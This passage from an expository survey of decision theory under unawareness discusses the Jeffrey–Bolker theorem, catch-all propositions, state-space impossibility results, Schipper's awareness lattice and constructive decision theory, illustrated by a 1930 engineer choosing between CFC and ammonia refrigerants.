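They describe their conditions as quite stringent, but the conditions are only sufficient, so an agent can choose well without meeting them. The builders of Iceland's first hydropower plant did so, even though their choice affected a climate they had not considered. A harder objection is that the agent cannot check either condition, because both refer to propositions she is unaware of. The best reply is that an outside observer with a longer list can check them, and the agent herself may have indirect evidence. Grant and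 Quiggin argue that she can't know for certain that she is unaware of something, where knowing for certain means that it is true in every state she considers possible. But she can infer from past surprises that her model is probably incomplete, and they suggest that she might then supplement expected utility with rules of thumb drawn from experience, such as the precautionary principle. Such rules can take loose account of many considerations, whereas a formal analysis needs a probability for every state and so, in practice, usually covers only a few propositions.

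## The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem and "none of the above"

In Savage's framework, an agent who suspects that her list of states is incomplete can represent this only by adding a state for "anything else", and she must then say what each act would yield in it. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and a representation theorem, the agent ranks propositions, and "something happens that is not on my list" is a proposition. She can rank it above some propositions and below others without describing what would happen. Philosophers disagree about whether every agent with a partial list has this proposition in her ranking. Even if she does, the ranking usually does not determine its probability.

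### Preferences over propositions

For Jeffrey, an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ if she would rather learn that $A$ is true than that $B$ is. Bradley points out that rain is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances. Jeffrey therefore treats states, outcomes and acts all as propositions. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will, such as "I choose CFC".

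The propositions form a *Boolean algebra*. If the algebra contains $A$ and $B$, it contains "not $A$" ($\neg A$) and "$A$ or $B$" ($A \vee B$). It therefore contains a tautology $T$, such as "$A$ or not $A$", and a contradiction $F$. The agent ranks every proposition except $F$. The engineer can choose ammonia or CFC, and ammonia either would or would not leak. This gives four fully specific combinations, so she has fifteen propositions to rank.

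If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, Jeffrey's formula for the utility of their disjunction, which he called its desirability, is

$$U(A \vee B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

"I choose ammonia" is the disjunction of "I choose ammonia and it would leak", worth −100, and "I choose ammonia and it would not leak", worth 0. If the probability of a leak is 0.1 whatever she chooses, the formula gives "I choose ammonia" a value of −10, as in Savage's framework.

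Jeffrey's weights are probabilities given the act, so an act can gain utility merely by being good news. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the problem with twins who think alike. Each twin does better by acting nastily, whatever the other does. She gets 7 instead of 5 if the other is nice, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is nasty. But if there is a 90% chance that they act alike, acting nicely has a utility of 4.5 under Jeffrey's formula and acting nastily only 1.6, because being nice is evidence that the other twin will be nice too. Broome concludes that the theory is safer as an account of how good it would be for a proposition to be true than as an account of what to do. The problem doesn't arise in the refrigerant example, because the engineer's choice is no evidence about whether ammonia would leak.

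*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* compares Savage's framework with the Jeffrey–Bolker framework on two requirements. A *rich* model includes every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about her own choices, and an *austere* model leaves out whatever she regards as impossible. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework meets both requirements, but Savage's meets neither, because it gives the agent no probabilities for her own acts and requires her to rank acts that nobody could perform.

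Austerity barely reduces the number of things the engineer has to rank. Once she has learned about ozone, she has eight fully specific combinations and so 255 propositions, compared with 256 functions in Savage's framework. But each of the 255 propositions describes something she thinks could happen. Richness is also relative to what she can entertain, so a model can be both rich and austere while omitting ozone loss.

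### Coarse and fine descriptions

Jeffrey's formula gives a proposition the same utility however the agent divides it up. To see why, let $\nu(A) = P(A)\,U(A)$. By the formula, $\nu$ adds up over incompatible propositions, just as probability does. If $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are incompatible and together make up $A$, then

$$\frac{P(A_1)U(A_1) + \dots + P(A_n)U(A_n)}{P(A)} = \frac{\nu(A_1) + \dots + \nu(A_n)}{P(A)} = \frac{\nu(A)}{P(A)} = U(A).$$

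The pieces do not appear in the final result, so any other division of $A$ would give the same answer. This property is called *partition invariance*. Suppose CFC costs the engineer 2 in cheap years and 8 in expensive ones, and the two are equally likely. She can list both cases or write their average, −5.

Some theories of choice lack this property. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) contrast expected utility with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, in which a cautious agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, she starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is then worth 4/9 + 1/9, or 5/9. If she first merges 0 and 1 into a single outcome, that outcome is worth 1/4 and the whole gamble only 4/9. The gamble's expected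 utility is 1 either way. An agent who follows the risk-weighted theory therefore needs outcomes that specify everything she cares about, which someone with a partial list cannot supply.

Partition invariance justifies evaluating a coarse proposition directly, but it does not guarantee a good evaluation, because it only relates the utilities that one agent assigns to propositions in one algebra. When the engineer of 1930 values "I choose CFC" at −5, her valuation is consistent with every finer description she has, but none of those descriptions mentions ozone. She might have chosen a lower value to allow for unpleasant surprises in general, but the formula does not require this.

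### The axioms and the theorem

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated the theorem for Jeffrey's model. It requires the following:

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two propositions other than $F$, and her ranking is transitive.
- **Averaging.** If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible and she prefers $A$ to $B$, then $A \vee B$ lies strictly between them. If she is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, she is also indifferent between each of them and $A \vee B$.
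- **Impartiality.** Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are pairwise incompatible, and she is indifferent between $A$ and $B$ but not between $A$ and $C$. If she is indifferent between $A \vee C$ and $B \vee C$, then she is indifferent between $A \vee D$ and $B \vee D$ for every $D$ incompatible with both $A$ and $B$.
- **Continuity.** Suppose a series of propositions, each weaker than the last or each stronger than the last, has $A$ as its limit. If $A$ lies strictly between $B$ and $C$ in her ranking, so do all the members of the series from some point on.
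- **Structure.** The algebra is complete and atomless. *Complete* means that it contains the disjunction of any set of its incompatible members, even an infinite set. *Atomless* means that every proposition except $F$ follows from a strictly stronger one that is not $F$.

Broome notes that Averaging is weaker than the corresponding axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, because the agent only has to combine propositions using the probabilities she already gives them, not probabilities that someone else has chosen.

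Impartiality provides a way to test whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both worth −100, and $C$ is worth 0 and has a probability of 0.2. If $A$ has a probability of 0.1 and $B$ has a probability of 0.2, then $A \vee C$ is worth about −33 and $B \vee C$ is worth −50. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two disjunctions only if $A$ and $B$ are equally probable, and impartiality ensures that the result is the same whichever third proposition she uses. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that the reason for this axiom comes from expected utility theory, which the axioms are supposed to establish, but he thinks Savage's P4 is no better off.

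If all the conditions hold, there is a probability function $P$ and a function $\nu$, which is additive like probability but can take negative values, such that the agent weakly prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when $\nu(A)/P(A) \geq \nu(B)/P(B)$. The ratio $\nu(A)/P(A)$ is her utility for $A$.

Bolker's later paper, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, clarifies the role of impartiality. For any utility level $x$, it considers the quantity $xP(A) - \nu(A)$, which is zero exactly when $A$ has utility $x$. Averaging and continuity already guarantee that some additive function of this kind exists for each level. But without impartiality, these functions need not come from a single $P$ and a single $\nu$, and the agent may have no probabilities in the usual sense.

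Averaging also excludes propositions with probability zero. If $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ has probability zero, the formula makes $A \vee B$ as good as $A$, but averaging requires it to be worse. Broome reports Bolker's answer that the agent can leave such propositions out of the algebra. In Savage's framework, an engineer who had considered ozone loss and ruled it out could keep it as a null event. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, she must either give it a positive probability or treat it like the contradiction, which she does not rank.

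### Atomlessness and coherent extension

In an atomless algebra, no proposition is a final outcome. Broome starts from one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may get cramp, and if she does, she may drown. The value of the swim therefore depends on probabilities, and so does the value of anything else she could describe.

No agent with finitely many propositions can satisfy this condition, because every finite algebra has *atoms*, which are propositions that cannot be divided any further. In the engineer's algebra, "I choose ammonia and it would leak" is an atom. The endless series of coin tosses that made P6 hold also works here. She can combine each of her propositions with the results of the tosses and treat propositions that differ only by an event of probability zero as the same. The result is a complete atomless algebra, although none of its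 propositions is about ozone.

Nobody ranks infinitely many propositions about coins. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, replies that completeness of preference and atomlessness are plausible requirements of rationality if they apply to possible extensions of the agent's ranking. On this view, her ranking is acceptable if it is *coherently extendable*, meaning that she could extend it to one that satisfies the axioms without contradicting any preference she already has.

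Joyce thinks the same defence fails for some structural assumptions. Peter Fishburn's rival theory, for example, requires acts that can offset anything that might happen. The agent would need an act that makes her indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and happiness. She can add coin tosses to her picture of the world without changing her mind about anything, but she cannot add an act like this because none exists. Joyce thinks Savage's constant acts have the same defect, and Bolker's theorem does not require them.

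Coherent extendability suits agents with partial lists, and Bradley uses it in his own account of limited awareness, but it is a weak condition. It requires only that some coherent extension exist, whether or not the evidence would support it. If the engineer ranks only "ammonia would not leak", the tautology and "ammonia would leak", in that order, her ranking has coherent extensions with every probability of a leak strictly between 0 and 1. The condition is also easy to meet when the new propositions concern ozone, since on the earlier numbers her preference for CFC has a coherent extension for any probability of ozone loss below about 0.5%.

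### How the catch-all enters the algebra

Let $K$ be the disjunction of everything on the agent's list. The algebra is closed under negation, so it contains $\neg K$ ("none of the above"), and the agent doesn't have to add it.

The meaning of $\neg K$ depends on what the tautology $T$ covers. If $T$ covers every way the world could be and the list has gaps, then $\neg K$ is a real possibility, an *objective catch-all*, and must have positive probability because averaging excludes zero. If $T$ covers only what the agent has listed, then $K$ is the tautology and $\neg K$ is the contradiction, which she does not rank. Bolker's theorem holds on both interpretations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

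Steele and Stefánsson choose the narrower tautology and replace the agent's algebra with a larger one when she becomes aware of more. They also consider leaving the catch-all in the theorist's model and representing the agent as giving it zero probability. They reject this because it describes her from a wiser person's point of view and adds nothing to an account of how she herself should reason. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, giving the catch-all zero probability would also violate averaging, unless she were indifferent between everything.

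### Is all awareness growth refinement?

De Canson (2024) defends the wider tautology in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. In the paper's example, someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. On what de Canson calls the orthodox view, the tautology is whatever is necessarily true, and a book need not be either of these. The recipient's algebra therefore contains "novel", "poems" and "other" from the start. When she hears about short stories, "other" splits into "short stories" and "something else still".

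The apparent expansion is then a refinement, as it would be if she learned that poems can be in verse or in prose. Her old propositions all survive, and she can make a new distinction. The engineer's discovery would likewise split "CFCs have some effect I have not listed" into "CFCs destroy ozone" and the remaining unlisted effects. If de Canson is right, awareness growth gives no reason to abandon the orthodox view.

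Many earlier writers avoided catch-alls because they saw no principled way to give one a probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon complained of their "utter intractability". De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a proposition without being able to spell it out. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental writing, "neither a novel nor poems" may be more probable than "a novel" or "poems". A physicist who knows how many theories have failed may be confident that nobody has yet formulated the right one. Propositions on the list can also be just as obscure as the catch-all. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "some other theory".

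This is a good answer to the complaint about probability, but Jeffrey's agent also needs a utility. The engineer might conclude from the record of earlier chemicals that CFC has a 2% chance of some serious unlisted effect. She could learn much less from it about how bad the effect would be, and she needs a view on that to rank "I choose CFC and something unlisted happens". This difficulty is easy to miss in the book case because an unfamiliar kind of book is unlikely to be a disaster. De Canson's paper is about belief and does not claim to solve it.

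An agent who has never thought "or something else" has no preferences involving that catch-all, so a representation theorem cannot derive its probability from her preferences, even if the catch-all is in her algebra, as it is on de Canson's view. Her ranking of the listed possibilities can be coherently extended with any probability for the catch-all between 0 and 1, and with any utility.

### Can an agent grasp the objective catch-all?

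Steele and Stefánsson make a more basic objection. They argue that to understand "every possibility other than those on my list", an agent would have to entertain a universal set of possibilities with the listed ones removed. She cannot do this because, by assumption, she cannot articulate some of the set's members, and the universal set may not even be a coherent idea. They grant that people have beliefs about very abstract propositions, but they doubt whether anyone can conceive of *all* other ways the world might be.

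People understand "it is not raining" without surveying everything it covers, so understanding a negation doesn't require such a survey. De Canson adds that an algebra records only logical relations between propositions, so nothing in it distinguishes "not raining" from a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson could answer that "not raining" has a familiar background, the weather, whereas "some other way the world might be" has none.

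But the engineer does not need anything that broad. "CFC has some effect that matters to my choice and is not on my list" has a familiar background, and she can understand it without knowing of such an effect. This proposition is close to what Steele and Stefánsson call a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for the possibilities that an agent cannot specify but thinks she may have left out. They accept subjective catch-alls for agents who suspect their lists are incomplete. Their argument therefore counts against the widest catch-all but not against the narrower one that an agent usually needs to make a decision.

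The two sides still disagree about agents who don't suspect that they have missed a possibility. For Steele and Stefánsson, such an agent has no catch-all, so the disjunction of her listed possibilities is a tautology and has probability 1. De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* argues that this has the absurd implication that someone who can name only two film genres, comedy and thriller, should be willing to bet her life that the next film will be one or the other. She may have failed to think of a third genre without believing that there is none.

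A defender of Steele and Stefánsson can reply that explaining the bet would make her suspect a gap in her list, and their model would then give her a subjective catch-all. This answers the objection for the literal bet. But the engineer of 1930 makes the same kind of bet when she chooses CFC, without anyone explaining it to her. Her expected utilities assume that the list is exhaustive, and the ozone layer is at risk if it isn't. De Canson's objection therefore succeeds as a criticism of the model's advice, but not as a claim about which wagers she would accept.

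De Canson proposes a tautology that covers everything the agent takes to be possible, whether or not she can articulate it. Someone who has not thought of a third genre then has a catch-all, unless she believes that there could not be one. If the engineer would have agreed, on reflection, that a new chemical might do something nobody had thought of, she has a catch-all even though she never used it. But an engineer who took Lovelock's "no conceivable hazard" to settle what was possible has none, so the discovery of ozone loss cannot be a refinement for her. De Canson treats mistaking one's list for a necessary truth as a case of an older problem, that real people fail to recognise which propositions are necessary. This diagnosis is fair, but it leaves the most overconfident agents without a model of how their awareness grows.

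### One ranking, many probabilities

Suppose the engineer does rank the catch-all. Savage's theorem gives every event exactly one probability, but Bolker's usually does not.

Set the utility of the tautology at 0, which is only a choice of scale, and pick a number $c$. Replace the agent's probabilities and utilities with

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\bigl(1 + c\,U(A)\bigr), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{U(A)}{1 + c\,U(A)}.$$

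As long as $1 + c\,U(A)$ is positive for every proposition she ranks, the new pair represents exactly the same preferences. The new probabilities are positive, and they add up correctly because $P'(A) = P(A) + c\,\nu(A)$. The tautology still has probability 1. Probability times utility is the same as before, so Jeffrey's formula still holds. The order of utilities is also unchanged, since for any two utilities $u$ and $v$

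$$\frac{u}{1+cu} - \frac{v}{1+cv} = \frac{u - v}{(1+cu)(1+cv)},$$

which is positive whenever $u$ is greater than $v$.

The table uses $c = 0.05$ and a new set of invented numbers for the engineer.

| | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 2% | −10 | 1% | −20 |
| A listed hazard | 8% | −5 | 6% | −6.67 |
| No hazard | 90% | 0.67 | 93% | 0.65 |

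An engineer who thinks an unlisted effect has a 2% chance and a utility of −10 therefore has the same preferences as one who gives it a 1% chance and a utility of −20. They also agree on how to rank the disjunction "some hazard, listed or not", which has a utility of −6 for the first engineer and −8.57 for the second, because both place it between its two parts. If no proposition in the algebra is worse than −10 or better than 0.67 on the first engineer's scale, other values of $c$ can give the unlisted effect any probability between 0 and 32%.

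This makes no difference to her choices among the propositions she ranks, but it matters for judging whether she is overconfident about her list and how she should revise her beliefs after a discovery. The odds of a listed hazard against no hazard also change, from 8:90 to 6:93, so her preferences alone don't determine which odds a rule about preserving old odds should preserve.

A finer list can narrow the range. Suppose the engineer splits "none of the above" into ozone loss, with a probability of 0.5% and a utility of −25, and everything else, with a probability of 1.5% and a utility of −5. The catch-all's average utility is still −10. But $c = 0.05$ would now give ozone loss a probability of −0.125%, which is impossible, so $c$ must be below 0.04 and the catch-all as a whole must have a probability above 1.2%.

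In general, a positive $c$ requires a lower limit on utility and a negative $c$ requires an upper limit. If utility has neither limit, $c$ must be zero and the probabilities are unique. Unlike Savage's agent, Jeffrey's does not have to rank gambles that assign arbitrary probabilities to outcomes, so her utilities can be unbounded, provided that $\nu$ stays finite. But Broome complains that nobody has explained intuitively what distinguishes preferences that are unbounded in both directions. An agent would find it hard to tell whether her own preferences are unbounded in this way.

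One reply in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes this non-uniqueness as a built-in form of imprecision. The analogy is limited because people with imprecise beliefs often cannot rank two options, whereas the engineer can rank any two, and each probability for the catch-all is paired with its own utility.

A direct comparison of likelihood would distinguish between the two sets of numbers in the table. Suppose the engineer doesn't care how a fair coin lands. Then "The next six tosses are all heads" has the same utility as the tautology, 0, so the transformation leaves its probability at 1/64, or about 1.6%. The probability of an unlisted effect cannot be 1% if she thinks it is more likely than six heads in a row, and it cannot be 2% if she thinks it is less likely.

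Suppose the engineer could choose whether to win a prize on six heads or on an unlisted effect. Her choice would not isolate her probabilities, because the prize may be worth more or less to her depending on what the effect turns out to be. Joyce instead starts from both the agent's preferences and her ranking of propositions by likelihood, and proves that her probabilities are then unique. He regards this as an improvement because he thinks it is a mistake to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire. But the engineer must then judge how likely an unlisted effect is without any help from her preferences. De Canson's examples suggest that she could look at the record of comparably novel chemicals. If two in every hundred of them had turned out to do serious harm that nobody foresaw, she would have some reason to think an unlisted effect more likely than six heads.

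## Theorems that start from the agent's own description of the world

Savage's and Bolker's theorems take the possibilities as given, so neither can represent the fact that the engineer has never thought of ozone loss. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that listing every state and adding to the model which possibilities she has in mind does not solve this problem if unawareness meets a few plausible conditions. Economists have since proved representation theorems that start from the agent's own description of her problem. These theorems apply to agents with partial lists, but most of them do little to show that such an agent chooses well.

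### Why one set of states is not enough

A standard model has a single set of states, $S$, and $\neg E$ contains every state outside the event $E$. For the model to represent the agent's mind, each state must also specify what she knows and what she has never thought of. Let $K(E)$ be the set of states in which she knows $E$ is true, and $U(E)$ the set of states in which she is unaware of $E$. The impossibility result assumes four conditions.

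| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | If she is unaware of $E$, she does not know $E$, and she does not know that she does not know it. | $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$ |
| KU introspection | She never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it. | $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$ |
| AU introspection | If she is unaware of $E$, she is unaware of being unaware of it. | $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$ |
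| Necessitation | She always knows what is true in every state. | $K(S) = S$ |

Suppose that in some state the engineer is unaware of ozone loss, $E$. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of $U(E)$. Plausibility, applied to $U(E)$, then implies that she does not know that she does not know $U(E)$. But by KU introspection there is no state in which she knows $U(E)$, so "she does not know $U(E)$" is true in every state, which makes it the event $S$. It follows that she does not know $S$, and this contradicts necessitation. In symbols,

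$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(S) = \emptyset.$$

So there is no state in which she is unaware of anything.

A standard model cannot distinguish between two descriptions that are true in the same states. "Ammonia would leak or it would not" is true in every state, and so is "the engineer does not know that she is unaware of ozone loss". The model treats these as one event, so the engineer must know both or neither. But she has no idea of ozone loss, so she can't understand the second description, though she can still know the first.

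Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation is the condition to give up, because the knowledge of an agent with genuine unawareness violates it. But dropping it is not enough. If the engineer knows whatever follows from what she knows, but does not know $S$, then she knows nothing at all, not even that ammonia can leak, because $S$ follows from every event. Rathke therefore proposes a revised version of necessitation and a more general knowledge operator. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) also disputes the result. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that, although one of them may not fit a standard state space, there is no reason to think that the other two don't.

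Savage's theorem is still true. His states can describe refrigerants without describing the engineer's mind, and her two-state table does not include ozone, so it does not have to represent her as unaware of it. The result is a problem for a theorist who wants one model to include both ozone loss and an engineer who has not thought of it.

### A state space for each level of awareness

Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, replaces the single set of states with several state spaces. The spaces form a *lattice*, meaning some are more expressive than others, and any two have a least expressive space above them and a most expressive space below them. Schipper developed this structure earlier with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier. For the refrigerants, the lattice could have four spaces.

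| Space | States | Who reasons with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and ozone | Leak or no leak, with CFC harmful or harmless to ozone (four states) | A decision-maker in 1974 who has read Molina and Rowland |
| Leaks only | Leak, no leak | The engineer of 1930 |
| Ozone only | CFC harmful, CFC harmless | An atmospheric chemist who has never thought about leaking refrigerators |
| Neither | One state, with no details | Someone who has thought about neither |

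Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer space. We find the counterpart by removing whatever the poorer space cannot express. For example, "ammonia would leak and CFC harms ozone" becomes "ammonia would leak" in the engineer's space, which cannot express whether CFC harms ozone.

An event consists of some states in one space and all their more detailed versions in richer spaces. The event "ammonia would leak" therefore contains one state from the engineer's space and two from the space of 1974. Its negation contains the corresponding states in which ammonia would not leak. The chemist's states belong to neither event, because his vocabulary has no word for leaks.

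This three-way division blocks the impossibility proof. "The engineer does not know that she is unaware of ozone loss" is now a tautology only within the spaces described in terms of ozone. According to *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper 2011), both introspection conditions still hold in the lattice, but knowing a tautology phrased in terms of ozone amounts to being aware of ozone. The last step of the proof then yields "she is unaware of ozone loss" again instead of a contradiction.

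An act assigns an outcome to every state in every space. "Choose CFC" yields the extra price in both of the engineer's states, but in the 1974 space it yields the extra price in two states and ozone loss in the other two. The agent's awareness determines how much of this assignment she sees.

The agent has a separate preference ranking $\succeq_S$ for each space $S$. Schipper uses Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's variant of Savage's theory, in which an act may yield a lottery with known chances in each state. Five of his six axioms are standard in that theory. For example, mixing two acts with the same third act must not reverse the preference between them. The sixth, *confined extensionality*, is new. Under this axiom, an agent at level $S$ is indifferent between two acts that have the same outcome in every state of $S$, whatever they yield in other spaces.

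Confined extensionality makes the theorem easy to prove. Since nothing outside $S$ matters to an agent at level $S$, Anscombe and Aumann's theorem applies to each space separately. It supplies a unique probability function $P_S$ and a utility function $U_S$ such that

$$f \succeq_S g \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{s \in S} P_S(s)\,U_S(f(s)) \;\geq\; \sum_{s \in S} P_S(s)\,U_S(g(s)).$$

On the earlier numbers, the engineer of 1930 prefers CFC. A decision-maker of 1974 who gives ozone loss a probability of 1% prefers ammonia, because its expected utility is −10 and CFC's is −14.95. Both maximise expected utility. If they are the same person at different times, she has violated no axiom, because five of the axioms, as well as state independence, apply only within a level.

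The theorem therefore allows her to think a leak has a probability of 0.1 in 1930 and 0.9 in 1974, even if she has learned nothing new about leaks. Only a further rule can connect the two probabilities. Her utilities can also change. Schipper shows that they stay the same (up to a change of scale) if she ranks lotteries over outcomes the same way at every level, but he expects this to hold only in special cases.

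The lattice has two limitations that matter for the refrigerant example. It varies the states but not the outcomes, so the engineer of 1930 must rank lotteries that include damage from ultraviolet light, which she has never thought of. This isn't a problem when the outcomes are sums of money, as in Schipper's business examples. The lattice also represents the discovery of ozone loss as a refinement, in which every richer state has a counterpart among her old ones. It therefore can't represent the discovery of a state that her old list excluded, as it would need to if both of her original states assumed that CFC was harmless.

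### Can choices reveal unawareness?

Schipper uses the theorem to distinguish being unaware of an event from assigning it zero probability. For example, three contracts for buying a firm differ only in a clause about a possible lawsuit, which the buyer may overlook.

| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit | What a buyer unaware of the lawsuit sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
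| Contract 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but prefers both to contract 3. A buyer who is certain there will be one prefers contracts 2 and 3 to contract 1. Only a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three. In general, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when she treats both the event and its negation as null in her choices, but no probability function can assign zero to both.

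This partly answers the worry that no choice could reveal what an agent is unaware of. But, as Schipper concedes, offering someone an act may make her aware of what it depends on. She might then choose $f$ over $g$, $g$ over $h$ and $h$ over $f$, because seeing $h$ alerted her to something. An observer could infer from this cycle that she had been unaware of something, but not what it was. The axioms are also hard to test at every level in practice, because an experimenter can mention new events to a subject but can't make her forget them.

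A theorist can also describe the unaware buyer by pooling all the spaces into one set and giving probability zero to every state outside her own space. This predicts the same choices, but Schipper calls it *impersonal* expected utility because the probabilities cannot be her own.

An observer can use the lattice to measure how much worse a choice is because of unawareness. By the standards of the 1974 decision-maker, the engineer's choice of CFC is worse than ammonia by 4.95. She cannot make this calculation herself, and no axiom requires her to move to a richer space or to distrust her own. Schipper says that, like Savage, he has no criterion for selecting a small world.

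### Programs in place of states

In Schipper's theory, the theorist still writes down every space. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) begins instead with sentences the agent might use. She has a finite set of *tests* (statements that are true or false) and a finite set of basic choices. She combines them into programs of the form "if this test is true, choose $a$; otherwise choose $b$", and has preferences over these programs. The theorem derives states and outcomes from her preferences, along with probabilities and utilities, so the description of the problem includes no states or outcomes.

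If the engineer's only test is "ammonia would leak", she has four programs to rank, apart from longer ones that amount to the same thing. On her original numbers, their expected utilities are:

| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| If ammonia would leak, choose CFC; otherwise choose ammonia | −0.5 |
| Choose CFC | −5 |
| Choose ammonia | −10 |
| If ammonia would leak, choose ammonia; otherwise choose CFC | −14.5 |

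An *atom* is a complete set of answers to the tests. With $n$ tests there are $2^n$ atoms, though the agent may exclude some because they conflict with her *theory*, the set of statements she takes for granted. Each program selects one basic choice at each atom.

The key axiom is *cancellation*. Take two lists of programs, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Suppose that at every atom consistent with her theory, the programs in one list select the same basic choices, equally often, as the programs in the other, though perhaps in a different order. If she weakly prefers $a_i$ to $b_i$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n-1$, then she must weakly prefer $b_n$ to $a_n$. Both lists give her the same basic choices at each of these atoms, so one list can't be better at every position.

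In the engineer's case, suppose one list contains the top and bottom programs in the table, and the other contains "choose ammonia" and "choose CFC". Whether or not ammonia would leak, each list selects CFC once and ammonia once. She prefers the top program to "choose ammonia", so cancellation requires her to like "choose CFC" at least as much as the bottom program. Both preferences express the same judgment, that CFC is better if ammonia would leak. In this case cancellation has the same effect as the sure-thing principle.

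Cancellation is more demanding with longer lists. Suppose there are two states and three prizes. If an agent prefers prize 1 in the first state and prize 2 in the second to the reverse, and prefers prize 2 in the first and prize 3 in the second to the reverse, then the agent must not prefer prize 3 in the first and prize 1 in the second to the reverse. Blume and colleagues give a transitive ranking that satisfies the sure-thing condition but violates this rule.

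If the agent can rank all the programs and her ranking satisfies cancellation, there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function for which she maximises expected utility. The states can be the atoms consistent with her theory. If she cannot rank every program, a stronger form of cancellation gives a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. She weakly prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. In a representation with only one utility function, a state may have to specify both facts about the world and how she would settle the comparisons she has left open.

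A derived state is therefore a set of answers to questions the agent already asks. The engineer of 1930 has two states because she has one test. If she adds the test "CFC harms the ozone layer", she has four. The framework also distinguishes between lacking this test and having it but taking "CFC is harmless" for granted. In the second case she has considered ozone loss, and the states in which it occurs are null.

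The outcomes derived in the proof can be as bare as "having chosen CFC in a state where ammonia would leak". This means the engineer doesn't have to list physical effects, but it also leaves her probabilities almost entirely undetermined. The two rows below both represent her ranking of the four programs, and each program has the same expected utility in both.

| Probability of a leak | Ammonia, leak | CFC, leak | Ammonia, no leak | CFC, no leak |
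|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −100 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −1 | 0 | −9 |

In the second row, CFC has a different utility in each state, as the late arrival on foot did in Bradley's bus example. Blume and colleagues accept this lack of uniqueness. For problems such as insurance, where the outcomes are sums of money given in advance, they add a requirement that the agent rank those outcomes the same way whichever test is true.

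An agent can satisfy cancellation and still choose inconsistently by ordinary standards. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share preferring radiation was 18% when the figures gave the number of patients who survived and 44% when equivalent figures gave the number who died. Someone who does not connect "90 of 100 live" with "10 of 100 die" treats them as unrelated tests, so she can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other while maximising expected utility in her own state space. If her theory includes the equivalence, cancellation requires her to choose the same treatment both times.

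Maximising expected utility in a state space of one's own is therefore a modest achievement. Blume and colleagues cite a result by the economist Grabiszewski that almost any complete and transitive ranking in a finite problem has an expected-utility representation in some state space, provided the ranking respects a monotonicity condition. The substance of expected utility comes from what the states and outcomes mean, and the engineer's states leave out ozone.

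Cancellation still constrains how she reasons with the tests she has. It requires her to be indifferent between any two programs that are logically equivalent given her theory, and even checking whether an atom is consistent with a theory can be computationally very hard. Blume and colleagues reply that someone who maximises expected utility given her own view of the world will satisfy the axiom without checking it, and they also weaken the assumption that she reasons by classical logic. But better logic would not have helped the engineer of 1930, who had no statement about ozone to reason from.

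### When the wording of the list matters

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, let preference depend on how a list divides up the possibilities. Their agent attaches a weight $\nu(E)$ to each event that a list might mention. Given a list $E_1, \dots, E_n$ that covers every state, she assigns $E_i$ the probability

$$P(E_i) = \frac{\nu(E_i)}{\nu(E_1) + \dots + \nu(E_n)}$$

and maximises expected utility. The weight of a combined event need not equal the sum of the weights of its parts.

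Suppose a householder gives flood a weight of 2, earthquake a weight of 2, the two described together a weight of 3, and no loss a weight of 7.

| How the policy lists the possibilities | Weights | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Flood; earthquake; no loss | 2, 2, 7 | 4/11, or about 36% |
| Flood or earthquake; no loss | 3, 7 | 3/10, or 30% |

If she values money linearly, \$1000 of cover is worth about \$364 to her when the policy lists the disasters separately and \$300 when it lumps them together. If the combined weight were 4 rather than 3, the two values would be equal. In general, the wording makes no difference when the weights are additive.

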